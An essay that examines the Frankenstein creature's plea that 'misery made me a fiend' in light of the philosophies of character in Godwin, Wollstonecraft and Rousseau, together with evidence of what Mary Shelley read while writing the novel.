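# Godwin, Wollstonecraft and Rousseau: the philosophy of character behind Frankenstein's creature

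## The creature's claim that misery made it a fiend

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818), a student named Victor Frankenstein builds a living being and abandons it on the night it wakes. The being, which is never named and which critics usually call the creature, grows up alone, commits several murders, and blames them on how people have treated it. Its defence rests on a view that many English radicals held in the 1790s, that moral character comes from what happens to a person rather than from a nature fixed at birth. Mary Shelley met versions of this view, here called the circumstances thesis, in the books of her parents, William Godwin and Mary Wollstonecraft, and in those of Jean-Jacques Rousseau.

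The creature makes its case on a glacier above Chamonix, where Victor has climbed alone. Victor's small brother William is dead, Justine Moritz, a servant of the family, has been executed for his murder, and Victor suspects that the creature did it. When the huge figure comes bounding towards him over the crevices, Victor calls it "Devil" and "vile insect" and threatens to trample it to dust. The creature answers that it expected this reception, since all men hate the wretched. It argues that Victor owes it something because he made it, and that it ought to have been his Adam but has become "the fallen angel". In the 1818 text, which Ohio State University's *Volume 2* reprints with notes for students, it tells him, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." It then offers him a bargain: "Make me happy, and I shall again be virtuous."

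Victor calls the creature a "fiend" a moment before the creature uses the word. Romantic Circles' *misery made me a fiend* points out that the creature takes up Victor's word and changes its meaning. Victor means a thing that is evil by nature, while the creature means one that its treatment has made evil. Victor tells the creature to be gone, but then follows it to a hut on the mountain to hear its story. On the way he feels for the first time "what the duties of a creator towards his creature were".

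### The creature's life

Victor brings the creature to life at Ingolstadt, a German university town, and runs from the room, horrified by its looks. The creature wanders into the forest. At first it cannot tell sight from hearing or smell, and it knows only light, hunger, thirst and cold. Over several weeks it learns to distinguish a herb from an insect and a blackbird from a sparrow. It finds a fire that beggars have left, enjoys the warmth, and burns its hand in the embers. The first man it meets shrieks and runs away, and the first village drives it out with stones.

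The creature hides in a hovel built against a cottage and watches the De Lacey family through a chink in the boards for most of a year. The De Laceys are French exiles, a blind old man with his son Felix and his daughter Agatha. The creature steals their food at night until it sees that they go hungry. It then lives on nuts and roots, and begins to cut their firewood and clear the snow from their path. It learns French by listening, and learns faster once Safie, the young woman Felix loves, arrives from Italy and needs lessons. It learns about empires and massacres from the history book Felix reads aloud, and about property and rank, of which it has none, from the family's talk. It finds a bag holding *Paradise Lost*, a volume of Plutarch's *Lives* and Goethe's *Sorrows of Werter*, and takes all three for true histories. It also finds Victor's laboratory journal in its coat pocket, with a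 description of its body that sickens it.

The creature finally visits old De Lacey while he is alone. De Lacey is blind and treats it kindly. He says that driving out even a real criminal would only make him desperate. Then the others come home. Agatha faints, Safie runs, and Felix beats the creature with a stick. It could tear him limb from limb but holds back. The family leaves for good, and the creature burns the empty cottage. On the road to Geneva it pulls a drowning girl out of a river. A countryman shoots it, and it vows vengeance on all mankind.

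Near Geneva the creature, now about eighteen months old, meets William. It assumes he is too young to have learned a horror of deformity and thinks it might bring him up as a friend. William screams, calls it an ogre, and threatens it with his father, M. Frankenstein. The creature grips his throat to silence him, and exults when he dies. It then takes a portrait from his body and slips it into the dress of Justine, whom it has never met. It says it learned to do such things from "the lessons of Felix, and the sanguinary laws of man".

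The creature tells Victor all this in the hut, then demands a female of its own kind, with whom it will go to South America and trouble nobody. Victor refuses at first, then relents and promises to make one. In the third volume he starts the work on a remote island in Orkney, but he becomes afraid of what a second such being and its offspring might do, and tears the half-made body apart while the creature watches. The creature then kills Henry Clerval, Victor's closest friend, and strangles Elizabeth, Victor's bride, on their wedding night. Victor hunts it into the Arctic and dies on the ship of Robert Walton, an explorer whose letters frame the whole novel. Walton finds the creature standing over the body. Its last speech is full of remorse and self-disgust, but it still complains of how it was treated, asking why nobody hates Felix or the man who shot it after it saved a child. It says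 that it will burn itself to death and goes off across the ice.

### Four claims in one plea

The creature's plea on the glacier packs together four claims, and a reader can accept some without the others.

- The creature was good at first. It offers as proof its care for the De Laceys.
- Ill treatment caused the change. "Misery made me a fiend" names a cause, and in the hut the creature repeats it in plainer words: "I am malicious because I am miserable."
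- The change can be reversed. The word that carries this is "again". With a companion, the creature tells Victor, its virtues "will necessarily arise".
- The blame falls largely on its maker. The plea implies this in its form, since "make me happy" is an order to Victor, and the speech around it is explicit: he has driven the creature from joy "for no misdeed".

Even if ill treatment did turn the creature to murder, it may be beyond reform. And if kindness would reform it, that does not show that it was good to begin with, because a being with no character at all might also become good in good company. The creature's charge against Victor is the hardest of its claims to derive from the others. If circumstances made the creature what it is, then presumably they also made Victor what he is, and he seems to have the same excuse. He nearly offers it at the opening of the second volume, where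 he says that he too began life "with benevolent intentions". The notes in the Ohio State University text set his words beside the creature's.

The creature wants something from Victor when it says that misery made it a fiend, and nearly everything in the story that favours it comes from its own account. Victor himself wonders whether the whole appeal is "a feint".

### Godwin, Wollstonecraft and Rousseau

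William Godwin (1756–1836), Mary Shelley's father, was a political philosopher and novelist. In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), he argued that circumstances form character and that, given all the circumstances, no one could have acted differently. His novel *Caleb Williams* (1794) is about a servant whom a rich murderer persecutes with false charges.

Mary Wollstonecraft (1759–1797) died eleven days after giving birth to Mary Shelley, who knew her mother only through books and other people's memories. Horrocks and Reuter, in *Mary Wollstonecraft*, describe her as a moral and political philosopher best known for two treatises. *A Vindication of the Rights of Men* came out in 1790 and *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792. In the second, she argues that much of what people took for women's natural weakness came from the way parents and teachers brought girls up.

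Rousseau (1712–1778) died before Mary Shelley was born. Like Victor, he came from Geneva, and she began the novel just outside the city. He held that human beings are good by nature and that society spoils them, and in *Emile* (1762) he described an education meant to prevent the damage. Shelley admired him but faulted him for leaving his five children at the Paris Foundling Hospital, a subject she returned to repeatedly in an essay on his life written some twenty years after the novel. In *Nothing More Unnatural*, O'Rourke (1989) reads the creature's complaint against its maker in light of that essay.

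### What Mary Shelley had read, and when

The plainest evidence is the book's dedication. Mary Shelley published the first edition anonymously, but she inscribed it "respectfully" to William Godwin, "Author of Political Justice, Caleb Williams, &c." The remaining evidence is in her journals and the yearly lists of books she kept with them. Its value depends on how the dates in them compare with when she wrote the novel.

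Robinson (1996), in *Introduction to The Frankenstein Notebooks*, worked out the stages of the novel's composition from the manuscripts. Mary Shelley began a story, now lost, in June 1816, when she was eighteen. Her journal's first surviving mention of the book is "write my story", on 24 July 1816, which the Shelley-Godwin Archive's *Frankenstein Chronology* places in the middle of a week's excursion to Chamonix and its glacier. She drafted the full novel between August or September 1816 and 17 April 1817, with alterations by her husband, the poet Percy Bysshe Shelley, and they had a fair copy ready for the printer by 13 May. Proofs followed in the autumn, and the first edition (the 1818 text) came out on 1 January 1818 in 500 copies. She revised the novel heavily for a one-volume edition published in October 1831 (the 1831 text). According to the University of Pennsylvania edition, the publishers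 encouraged revisions because they could then take out a new copyright. The creature's plea on the glacier is the same in both texts.

She began reading Godwin well before that. The Reading Experience Database, an Open University collection of evidence about what people in Britain read, records her reading *Political Justice* "all the morning" on 20 September 1814. She was seventeen and had eloped with Percy Shelley in July. The journal records her reading the book on 21 more days before 20 October. The database also shows that she read her mother's *Posthumous Works* on 10 October, and the journal for that autumn includes an entry for Wollstonecraft's unfinished novel, *The Wrongs of Woman*. Her 1815 reading list in the database includes Rousseau's *Confessions*, *Emile* and his novel *La Nouvelle Héloïse*. It also includes *Paradise Lost*, Plutarch's *Lives* and *Werter*, the three books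 the creature finds in *Frankenstein*, which she began the next year.

Mary Shelley did other relevant reading while she was writing the novel, sometimes on the same day. The Reading Experience Database records that on 1 August 1816, in Geneva, she wrote and also read Rousseau's *Reveries*. On 19 September she read "the letters of Emile". The database lists this as *Emile*, but she may have meant Rousseau's unfinished sequel, which is written in letters. She read *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* on 7 December and finished it on the 9th. The timing counts against tracing Safie, whose mother taught her "independence of spirit", to that week's reading, because Robinson thinks that Mary Shelley had drafted the long chapter on Safie's arrival by about 5 December. But she may have known the book for years, and she kept revising the chapter into the spring. She returned to *Political Justice*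 between 18 March and 2 April 1817, in the last weeks of the draft.

Mary Shelley read the *Confessions* again between 16 October and 3 November 1817. O'Rourke says she was transcribing *Frankenstein* at the time, but by Robinson's dates she had finished copying it in May and was correcting proofs. Her 1815 reading is therefore the one that could have shaped the draft.

None of these entries mentions Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), which describes human beings before society and is the most important book for understanding the creature's time in the forest. In *The Monstrosity of Representation*, Bök (1992) reviews the critic David Marshall's case for its influence and finds it circumstantial, because it rests on resemblances and on the discussions of Rousseau in Mary Shelley's parents' books. Shelley's later essay shows that she came to know Rousseau's argument, but it is unclear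 whether she knew it at first hand in 1816. The lack of a journal entry is only weak evidence that she didn't, because the diary from May 1815 to July 1816 is lost.

### The theory of mind behind the plea

Godwin, Wollstonecraft and Rousseau all worked with a theory of mind that goes back to John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Locke denied that anyone is born with ideas or principles already in the mind. He compared the newborn mind to blank paper and held that its ideas come from experience, either through the senses or from the mind's noticing its own activity. The mind then builds complicated ideas out of simple ones. An impression is whatever reaches the mind through experience and leaves an effect. Ideas that a person has experienced together later bring each other to mind, which is called the association of ideas. In Locke's example, a child whose nursemaid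 tells stories of goblins in the dark may never again be able to think of darkness without fear. Locke treated such links mainly as a source of error, but the physician David Hartley used them to explain the whole mind, including moral feeling, in *Observations on Man* (1749). An infant gets food and comfort from certain people, so the sight of them becomes pleasant, then their happiness does, and in time the child wishes others well without any thought of reward; cruelty can develop from pain by the same steps.

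Mary Shelley was reading Locke while she drafted the novel. Her journal entry for 17 November 1816 is "Write - read Locke", and two days later she finished the first book of the *Essay*, his attack on innate principles. She was still reading him on 1 December, the same day Percy Shelley was reading *Political Justice*.

The creature's account of its first weeks, in which confused sensations slowly separate into distinct ideas, could illustrate Locke's *Essay*. But a strict follower of Locke would object to the creature's claim that "I was benevolent and good", because a mind that begins as a blank page has no benevolence in it. Rousseau could defend the claim, since he thought pity natural. On Hartley's account the creature had to acquire its goodness, and it probably did so by watching the De Laceys through the chink in the cottage wall. The creature half concedes this in the 1818 text.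 It tells Victor that Plutarch made it admire peaceful lawgivers because it had the De Laceys in front of it, and that it might have felt otherwise if the first human it met had been a young soldier "burning for glory and slaughter".

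## Godwin: character made by circumstances, and the doctrine of necessity

Godwin took Hartley's account of how a mind acquires its feelings and used it to argue about government. If bad institutions make people bad, then better ones, or none at all, might make them good. He set out his view of character in an early chapter of *An Enquiry concerning Political Justice* (1793), "The Moral Characters of Men Originate in their Perceptions". By the third edition (1798), he had recast the chapter as "The characters of man originate in their external circumstances". There he argues that nobody is born with a bias towards one character or another, and that people's dispositions "flow entirely from the operation of circumstances and events" on a mind that can receive impressions. He can think of only three things that might shape a mind independently of circumstances: innate principles, instincts,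 and the body a child is born with, along with whatever affected it in the womb.

An innate principle would be a truth that everyone is born believing. Godwin thinks people suppose a belief is innate when they cannot explain where it came from. He sees no need to add innateness as a cause, because argument, imitation, inclination and early prejudice can account for almost any opinion. His stronger reason, which Locke had also used, is that nobody is born with the ideas a principle requires. Every principle is a proposition, and a proposition joins at least two ideas. A baby born believing that "virtue is a rule to which we are obliged to conform" would already have to know what virtue, a rule and an obligation are, and philosophers still disagree about virtue.

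Godwin makes the same complaint about "instinct", a word that he thinks names an unknown cause and discourages people from looking for the real one. In his account, a baby's fingers close when something touches its palm, but the baby does not yet mean to hold anything. After enough repetitions it notices what its hand is doing and begins to reach for things on purpose, including a candle flame, because it has never felt a burn. Frankenstein's creature puts its hand into the beggars' fire in much the same way. A frown means nothing to a baby until it has learned that frowns go with anger. Fear is also learned, because it "is a species of foresight" and foresight comes from experience.

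Rousseau thought self-preservation and pity were natural, but Godwin denies that either is an instinct. He argues that wanting to go on living means preferring existence to non-existence, which nobody can do before finding out what is good about existence. He explains pity by the association of ideas. When a child who has cried in pain hears someone else cry, the sound brings back the child's own pain. The creature could have acquired pity in this way. But this explains only why another person's cries are unpleasant, and someone who finds them unpleasant might walk away rather than help.

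Godwin says it would be "ridiculous to question" that newborns differ. A robust infant and a sickly one are very different beings, and each child already has a certain character at birth. But he thinks these differences amount to "almost nothing" beside what comes later. Adult character keeps changing. Generous people turn selfish, and a man who meets a dear friend after twenty years may find nothing left of what he loved. If settled habits can vanish like that, he argues, traces from the womb can hardly last. He also gives little weight to bodily differences. A lord's child and a porter's, swapped in the cradle, would learn to carry loads about equally well, and wise people can be tall or short, graceful or deformed.

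Godwin thinks breeding matters a great deal in animals and very little in people, and he suspects this is because people learn so much from those who came before them. He allows that if each person "had to begin absolutely de novo", inborn differences might show as strongly in people as in horses. The creature spends its first weeks in almost exactly that position, so on Godwin's own terms, whatever Victor built into it should count for more than it would in a human child, at least until it finds the De Laceys.

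Godwin is also sure that bad impressions need not last. "Nothing will be more easy" than for a sensible guardian to remove one, provided the guardian understands it and starts early enough. He thinks an impression that might have decided someone's whole life could, under other circumstances, lose its force in half an hour. This supports the creature's promise that it would be virtuous again. But the creature has no guardian, and it is hard to say whether a being less than two years old, with the mind and strength of an adult, is still young enough for Godwin's remedy.

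### Necessity

In Book IV of the 1793 edition, Godwin turns from how people get their characters to whether they could act differently. He calls actions necessary, meaning that anyone with a complete view of a man's circumstances would find that the man "could not in any moment of his existence have acted otherwise".

Godwin's argument begins with matter. Nobody has ever seen what makes one event follow another. A man who examined gunpowder without having seen it burn could not work out that it explodes. If he knew only that balls are solid, he could not say whether a ball that strikes another will stop, bounce back or roll on. People learn such things by repeatedly seeing one kind of event follow another, which is called constant conjunction, and from that alone they conclude that the two are necessarily connected. His notes refer readers to the Scottish philosopher David Hume for a longer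 version of the argument.

Godwin then argues that everyone already behaves as if minds are regular in the same way as matter. We could learn nothing from history if the same temptations did not tend to produce the same acts. Flatterers expect flattery to work. A farmer relies on people to buy his corn as confidently as on the season to ripen it, and a labourer no more suspects that his employer will refuse to pay him than that his tools will fail to cut. If regularity is the only evidence for necessity in matter, and minds are regular too, we have the same evidence for necessity in minds.

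Godwin says that even the word "character" assumes necessity. A man's character is "the result of a long series of impressions" that have altered his mind and that let other people predict what he will do. Only a strong reason or an extraordinary event can change it. The creature tells its story as a series of such impressions, including the stones, the stick and the gunshot, and expects Victor to see how it came to kill.

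A man may give his neighbour excellent reasons for doing something and still fail to persuade him, which might suggest that the neighbour has a power to resist any motive. Godwin replies that matter also behaves unexpectedly. When an experiment that has worked a hundred times fails, the chemist looks for a cause he missed, and Godwin thinks that anyone who studies human conduct should do the same. His reply shows that surprises are compatible with necessity, but not that there is always a hidden cause to find. Godwin expects one because physical science had found so many, although in 1793 nobody had a comparable record for minds.

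Godwin has another argument that does not depend on regularity. Believers in free will have to say which movements are free. They cannot mean involuntary ones, such as a newborn's cries, because nobody is responsible for those. But a voluntary movement is one that a person makes for a purpose, so it comes from the person's idea of that purpose. Any part of it that came from elsewhere would be involuntary. Saying that the mind determines itself doesn't help. If a choice is free only because an earlier choice produced it, the earlier choice needs another before it, and the series never reaches a free act.

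Godwin and his opponents disagree about whether a motive can count in favour of an act without determining it. Godwin compares motives to weights in a pair of scales, where the heavier side must sink. The comparison assumes that motives have their weights before anyone chooses between them. His opponents deny this, holding that the mind can make the weaker motive the stronger by choosing it. Godwin answers that in that case the mind has already made its choice, and the motive is only a pretext.

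Hume, starting from similar premises, drew the milder conclusion that everyone has always accepted both necessity and liberty, in any reasonable sense of the words. Godwin admits that people are free in an everyday sense when they do what they have decided to do and nobody forces them. But he thinks that people's ideas of guilt and blame depend on a stronger freedom that does not exist.

### The murderer, the knife and the dagger

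In the next chapter of Book IV, Godwin considers what necessity means for morality. He says that necessity abolishes virtue if virtue requires a power to act or not to act in exactly the same circumstances. He instead defines virtue as the application of a person's capacities to the general good, and duty as their best possible application. A good man is then much like a good knife, since people prefer a sharp knife to a blunt one and would rather see it carve food than wound someone. Unlike a knife, a man can be moved by motives, but Godwin thinks this difference is no deeper than the one between a brass candlestick and an iron one, which a magnet can move.

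Godwin says that people hate a murderer more than his knife partly because the murderer is more dangerous. In Book VII, on crime and punishment, he writes that "the assassin cannot help the murder he commits any more than the dagger." He allows only practical differences between them. A dagger that has killed a thousand people is hardly more likely to kill again, but a man forms habits, and what moved him once may move him again. Godwin thinks we should disapprove of vice as we disapprove of "an infectious distemper", which is a reason to contain and cure the disease but not to hate the patient.

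Desert has no place in this scheme. Godwin observes that many people would not be content to send a murderer to an uninhabited island where he could never hurt anyone again, but would want him to suffer as well. He replies that "there is no such thing as desert", and that someone who inflicts pain purely because of the past is like a child who beats the table, or like Xerxes, the Persian king who had the sea whipped. Many readers will accept this, but they may balk at the other half of the doctrine, that an innocent man is as proper a subject for harm as a guilty one if hurting him would do enough good.

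Godwin applies the rule to one's own conduct too. A person who repents treats a past act as if it could have gone otherwise. Someone who believed in necessity would disapprove of the act, but would no more repent of it than of a stranger's. Remembering which errors are most tempting might still help that person avoid them. The creature's self-disgust at the end of the novel is very different from this disapproval without repentance.

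Godwin argues in Book VII that a being who lives completely alone is neither virtuous nor vicious, because it can't affect anyone else's happiness. He is answering people who imagine two such beings, one who would be kind in company and one who would be cruel, and who claim that the kind one deserves happiness more. "The true solitaire cannot be considered as a moral being", he writes, unless morality means only looking after oneself. This affects the creature's first claim, that it was once good. By Godwin's test, the creature was neither good nor bad when it was alone in the forest. It became a moral being when it began to help the De Laceys, so its goodness can't have begun before then.

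### What Victor ought to do

If Victor followed these rules after William's murder, he would have to stop asking what the killer deserves and ask which of his possible actions would do the most good from then on. As long as Justine is alive, it seems plain that he should try to save her by telling the court what he knows. In the novel he keeps quiet because he expects people to think him mad.

By the time Victor meets the creature on the glacier, Justine is dead and he wants revenge. Godwin forbids revenge because it inflicts suffering for what is "past and irrecoverable". He allows force against an attack that is under way, and he allows making someone suffer wherever this will clearly do more good than harm. Victor could therefore lock the creature up to prevent another murder, if he had any way to hold it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* explains that Godwin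 would take away a person's liberty only as a temporary restraint, so Victor could not keep it locked up indefinitely. He could even kill it, if he had good grounds to think that more people would die otherwise and that nothing milder would work. One of Godwin's examples is putting an innocent man to death because he carries a plague, and the creature would likewise be killed because it is dangerous, not because it is guilty.

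Godwin, however, would start with the truth and the causes of the crime. If the creature is right that these were loneliness and ill treatment, the best way to prevent another murder is to find it company. The creature's happiness also counts, because justice for Godwin covers any being that can feel pleasure and pain. Victor has to weigh all this against the harm a second creature might do. When he tears the female apart, he is at least reasoning about the future, as Godwin would want, but he reasons badly. If Godwin is right that circumstances form character, hers would depend mostly on how others treated her. Victor also fails to consider what the creature, which is watching, will do next.

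### Where the argument is weakest

The doctrine of necessity does not establish that circumstances form character. If the creature had been evil from the moment it woke, its murders would have followed from its nature as inevitably as they follow from its misery in the novel, and it could not have helped committing them. Godwin's denial that anyone deserves punishment would therefore apply even if the creature had been born evil. The claim that misery made it a murderer has to rest on Book I.

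The most important step in Godwin's argument is his claim that "the same moral train" would produce "nearly the same man". He asks us to imagine someone who has heard every argument that some famous person heard, and felt every excitement, in the same proportions from month to month. The same arguments, he says, "must surely have produced the same opinions". Godwin asserts this without proving it. It holds only if the two people take in what they hear in the same way, which anyone who believes in inborn temper will deny. His evidence suggests that neither size, health, rank nor ancestry decides who becomes wise, but it does not rule out that one baby is more irritable than another and grows up differently as a result.

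Nobody could run the experiment, either, because Godwin himself says no two educations are ever equal. If two brothers raised in one house turn out differently, he can always attribute it to an impression nobody noticed. He accuses his opponents of explaining huge effects by "subtle and imperceptible differences" in the body, yet his own explanation can be just as hard to check.

The denial of desert also weakens the creature's complaint that Victor drove it from joy "for no misdeed". If nobody deserves anything, the creature did not deserve better treatment, and Victor's own circumstances excuse him. The creature's revenge is hardest to justify, because it kills Clerval and Elizabeth to punish Victor for what he could not help doing.

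But Godwin keeps duty, and also rights in the sense of claims on people who have duties. Victor knows the creature's history and how to make it a companion, so he can do more for it than anyone else alive. On Godwin's definition of duty, that is enough to give the creature a claim on him. But Victor owes it nothing extra for having made it, except so far as that put him in a position to help. Godwin notoriously argued that someone who could save only Archbishop Fénelon, a great moral writer, or his own mother from a burning room should save Fénelon, because Fénelon would do more for mankind. The creature is closest to Godwin when it says "Make me happy, and I shall again be virtuous", because there it gives Victor a motive and a prediction and says nothing about fault.

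### What Godwin took back

Godwin revised *Political Justice* twice in the 1790s. In the 1798 edition, he says that calling actions necessary means that someone who knew all of a person's circumstances could predict his conduct as surely as any event in inanimate nature. This is more cautious than the 1793 definition, but he kept the comparison of the assassin to the dagger and, in the next chapter, the older statement that nobody could have acted otherwise. In that chapter he also limits his rejection of guilt and desert to the "abstract and general sense" in which people have sometimes used the words. He had promised that belief in necessity would make people calm about whatever happens, and he now adds that they should expect the calm to be temporary.

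Godwin changed his mind more seriously about feeling. In 1793 he had held that someone who sees the truth clearly will act on it. In a note from 1800, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), he listed among the book's errors its neglect of the principle that "feeling, and not judgment, is the source of human actions". He blamed this error on the strict Calvinism of his schooling and credited Hume with correcting it. In a similar note from 1798, printed in Paul's *William Godwin* (1876), he wrote that reason cannot move a limb and can only compare the things people want and find ways to get them. He also granted that people inevitably care more about those close to them, and that within limits this is hardly a fault. These changes would alter the advice to Victor, who could not expect to reform the creature by argument alone. The companionship it asks for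 would probably do more.

In the 1798 note Godwin also accepts that there are "differences of the highest importance" between newborns, though the edition he had just published treated those differences as almost negligible. He insists that the book's main conclusions still hold. That may be true of his politics, since a bad government can ruin people who differ at birth as easily as people who are born alike. But the change is hard to reconcile with his claim that "it is impression that makes the man".

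In *Thoughts on Man, His Nature, Productions and Discoveries* (1831), Godwin argues at length for inborn differences. He writes that children come into the world with "various dispositions", and that anyone who watches a baby in its first months can see that it has a temper of its own. The French philosopher Claude-Adrien Helvétius had held that all minds are equal at birth and that education accounts for their later differences, but Godwin now says that "this is not true". His view of free will changed less. In another essay of *Thoughts on Man*, he still thinks that the case against it "seems to amount to" a demonstration, though he admits that the dispute is not settled.

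Most of the inborn differences Godwin describes in 1831 are talents for music, painting or poetry. He welcomes them because, in his view, they mean that nearly every child is suited to excel at something. None of his examples is a child born cruel, so he gives Victor no support for calling the creature a fiend by nature. But if tempers differ from birth, another being might have suffered the same misery without killing anyone.

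## Rousseau's natural man and Wollstonecraft on early education

Godwin gives the creature grounds for promising to reform but denies that it had any goodness to begin with, whereas Rousseau allows it some. In the *Discourse on Inequality*, Rousseau tries to work out what human beings would be like without anything society has given them, and he finds them harmless and capable of pity. He presents this as conjecture rather than history. He proposes to start by "dispensing with the facts" and to reason about a condition that perhaps never existed, as physicists do when they guess how the earth formed.

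### Natural man

Rousseau's natural man lives alone in the forest. He eats under an oak, drinks from the nearest stream and sleeps at the foot of the tree. He has no language or property, and he wants only food, a mate and rest. Men and women meet by chance and part just as easily. A mother feeds her child until it can find its own food, and soon afterwards the two no longer recognize each other.

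According to Rousseau, two principles move natural man before he can reason. One is *amour de soi*, the concern of any animal for its own preservation. The other is pity, a dislike of seeing any sentient being suffer, especially one like itself. Pity keeps self-preservation from doing much damage. A strong man will not take food from a small child or a feeble old man if he hopes to find his own elsewhere. Rousseau states the rule as "Do what is good for you with the least possible harm to others."

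Rousseau seems to give two answers on whether natural man is good. In the main text he says that people without duties or moral relations could be neither good nor bad. In a note he says that "man is naturally good" and that he believes he has demonstrated it. These answers are compatible if "good" in the note means only that natural man feels pity and does not want to hurt anyone. In that sense the creature could have been good from the start, though it could not yet have been virtuous.

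*Amour-propre* comes later, when families have settled near one another. People gather in front of their huts to sing and dance, and each begins to look at the others and to want them to look back. The handsomest, the strongest and the most eloquent win the most regard. Vanity, scorn, shame and envy follow. *Amour-propre* is self-regard that depends on these comparisons, and it leads each person to rate himself above everyone else.

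This is why natural man fights but does not take revenge. Two natural men may quarrel over a meal, but each first compares the difficulty of winning with the trouble of finding food elsewhere. After a few punches, the winner eats and the loser looks elsewhere. For Rousseau, an act is an offence because of the scorn or the wish to hurt behind it, and someone who never compares himself with others cannot feel scorned. He sees a theft as a natural event. At most he hits back on the spot, as a dog bites a stone thrown at it. Once people expect respect, they often find the contempt in an injury harder to bear than the injury itself, and their revenge becomes terrible.

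In *Emile*, Rousseau applies the same idea to one imaginary boy. Since the child is good by nature, his tutor's first job is to keep vice and error away from him, and lessons in virtue can wait. The tutor brings him up in the country, lets him learn more from things than from people's orders, and delays for as long as possible the comparisons with others that feed *amour-propre*. Frankenstein's creature is isolated too, but has no tutor to do any of this for it.

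### The creature's first months

O'Rourke reads the creature's early life as a rapid version of this history, which in Rousseau takes thousands of centuries. He argues that the creature's mind is not blank when it wakes. It shuts its eyes against strong light by reflex, but the darkness that follows "troubled" it, although darkness does not hurt. O'Rourke contrasts this with Adam in *Paradise Lost*, who calmly supposes, as he falls asleep for the first time, that he is ceasing to exist. O'Rourke attributes the creature's unease to the instinct of self-preservation, but the single word "troubled" is weak evidence for that. Rousseau's natural man fears pain and hunger but has no idea of death, and Godwin denied that self-preservation was an instinct at all. The creature mentions a fear of death only later, after it has learned a good deal from the De Laceys, and O'Rourke treats this as a sign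 that it is leaving the state of nature.

The creature's decision to stop taking the De Laceys' food is better evidence. O'Rourke calls this "the best argument for the original goodness of the monster", because compassion overrides self-preservation. But the creature can feed itself from the wood, so it behaves just as Rousseau expects natural man to behave when he can eat elsewhere. It goes further than natural man when it cuts the family's firewood, because natural man has no neighbours he knows well enough to help. O'Rourke thinks compassion leads the creature directly to a desire for company, a step he finds much harder to trace in Rousseau. None of this settles whether the compassion was inborn, since the creature had been watching the family for some time before it gave up their food.

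The creature shows signs of *amour-propre* during the language lessons. "I may boast that I improved more rapidly than the Arabian", it tells Victor, referring to Safie. O'Rourke also cites the creature's complaint that even Satan had fellow devils "to admire and encourage him", in which it compares itself to the leader rather than a follower. Strength, eloquence and beauty were among the qualities that first won people regard in Rousseau's village. The creature has the first two in abundance, but it is hideous.

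When the first villagers throw stones at the creature, it runs away and finds shelter elsewhere. After Felix beats it, it declares "everlasting war against the species", and above all against its maker. Both encounters are violent, but it reacts differently to the second because it had expected something better. It had noticed that the De Laceys never turned the poor away. It wanted more than food, since it was asking for kindness and sympathy, but it says, "I did not believe myself utterly unworthy of it". O'Rourke concludes that the rejection wounded its *amour-propre*, which a wish for revenge requires on Rousseau's account.

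That seems partly right, but thinking oneself not utterly unworthy of kindness is very different from thinking oneself better than everyone else, and looks more like self-respect. O'Rourke accepts that Mary Shelley blurs Rousseau's distinction, and points out that her mother had argued strongly for self-respect. The creature has also just lost the only people it loves, and grief might have enraged it whatever it thought of its own worth.

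The creature still feels pity after its declaration of war, as it shows when it saves the drowning girl. This fits Rousseau's view that education and habit can corrupt our natural qualities but cannot destroy them. One of his examples is Alexander of Pherae, a Greek tyrant who stayed away from tragedies in case anyone saw him weep, yet listened unmoved to the cries of citizens he had ordered killed.

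The most striking parallel is in Rousseau's reply to Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who thought that people without a government would be at war with one another. Hobbes had called the evil man a robust child. Rousseau allows that a being with a man's strength and a child's dependence might go to any excess, even strangling a little brother who annoyed him. But he says that the state of nature never produces such a being, because people are weak while they depend on others and free by the time they are strong. Victor does produce one, since the creature is stronger than any man when it wakes and needs other people as a child does. It also strangles Victor's little brother, to stop him screaming. Rousseau's account therefore supports the creature's claim that it was not made for murder, while suggesting that leaving it alone was dangerous from the start.

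### Wollstonecraft on first impressions

Wollstonecraft has less hope than Godwin that people can overcome their early experiences. In chapter VI of *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, she distinguishes two ways ideas become associated. In instantaneous association, facts learned at different times lie unused until some chance event suddenly connects them. She thinks this depends more on the mind's original temper than on the will, and that it is the essence of genius. Education can give a genius more material but cannot create the gift.

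Wollstonecraft argued that habitual associations formed in childhood affect moral character and give the mind a turn that usually lasts for life. Those formed by accident before the body matures "can seldom be disentangled by reason", because one idea mechanically brings back the other, especially in someone who has had little practice in thinking. By the time a person might be able to examine these associations, they have already shaped what the person enjoys and fears. Godwin, by contrast, thought that a sensible guardian could easily remove a bad impression.

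Wollstonecraft uses these early associations to explain the faults men find in women. First impressions govern both sexes, she argues, but men's business forces them to think about dry matters, which weakens the old associations. Girls are "made women of when they are mere children". Everything around them, including the books written for them, teaches them to connect their worth with their looks. When they begin to act for themselves, they find they can get pleasure and power only by exciting men's feelings, which strengthens the association.

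Her examples are common jokes of the time. Men laughed at women for repeating phrases they had learned by rote, but Wollstonecraft asks how else women could learn when they were praised most for obeying without argument. Men also complained that women preferred rakes to men of sense. She answers that a rake knows how to work on the feelings, which women have been taught to cultivate, while a sensible man's merits appeal to an understanding they have had no chance to develop. She adds that men do not fall in love with sense either. To blame women for faults they could hardly have avoided is therefore "unreasonable, as well as cruel". This conclusion requires only that the faults be very hard to avoid for someone with that upbringing, not that Godwin's doctrine of necessity be true.

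In chapter II of the *Vindication*, Wollstonecraft also compares women to army officers, who likewise go into society before they have learned to think. The officers too become fond of dancing, dress and flirtation, and submit blindly to authority. She argues that if men with a similar education acquire similar faults, the faults do not come from being female. Her portrait of the officers is closer to satire than to evidence, but the test is sound, and better than any comparison Godwin makes between people brought up differently.

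Wollstonecraft sets two limits to the power of circumstances. One is "native vigour", an inborn strength of mind that lets a person overcome a bad education. She says that this "falls to the lot of very few amongst mankind", so nobody has a right to expect it of women in general. The other is reason, which she thinks can make a person independent of everything except God. In chapter II she even says that "every being may become virtuous by the exercise of its own reason", whatever circumstances have done to its abilities.

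Wollstonecraft's claim that reason can free everyone seems to conflict with her view that it can seldom undo early associations. She probably means that everyone has the capacity, but that most people need help to develop it while they are young. She doubts that parents can do this alone, and says that not much can be expected of education until society changes. Her proof that everyone has the capacity is theological. She argues that if God had created even one being with positively bad inclinations, we would have to stop believing in God or believe that God was a devil. This proof does not apply to the creature, whose maker was Victor rather than God.

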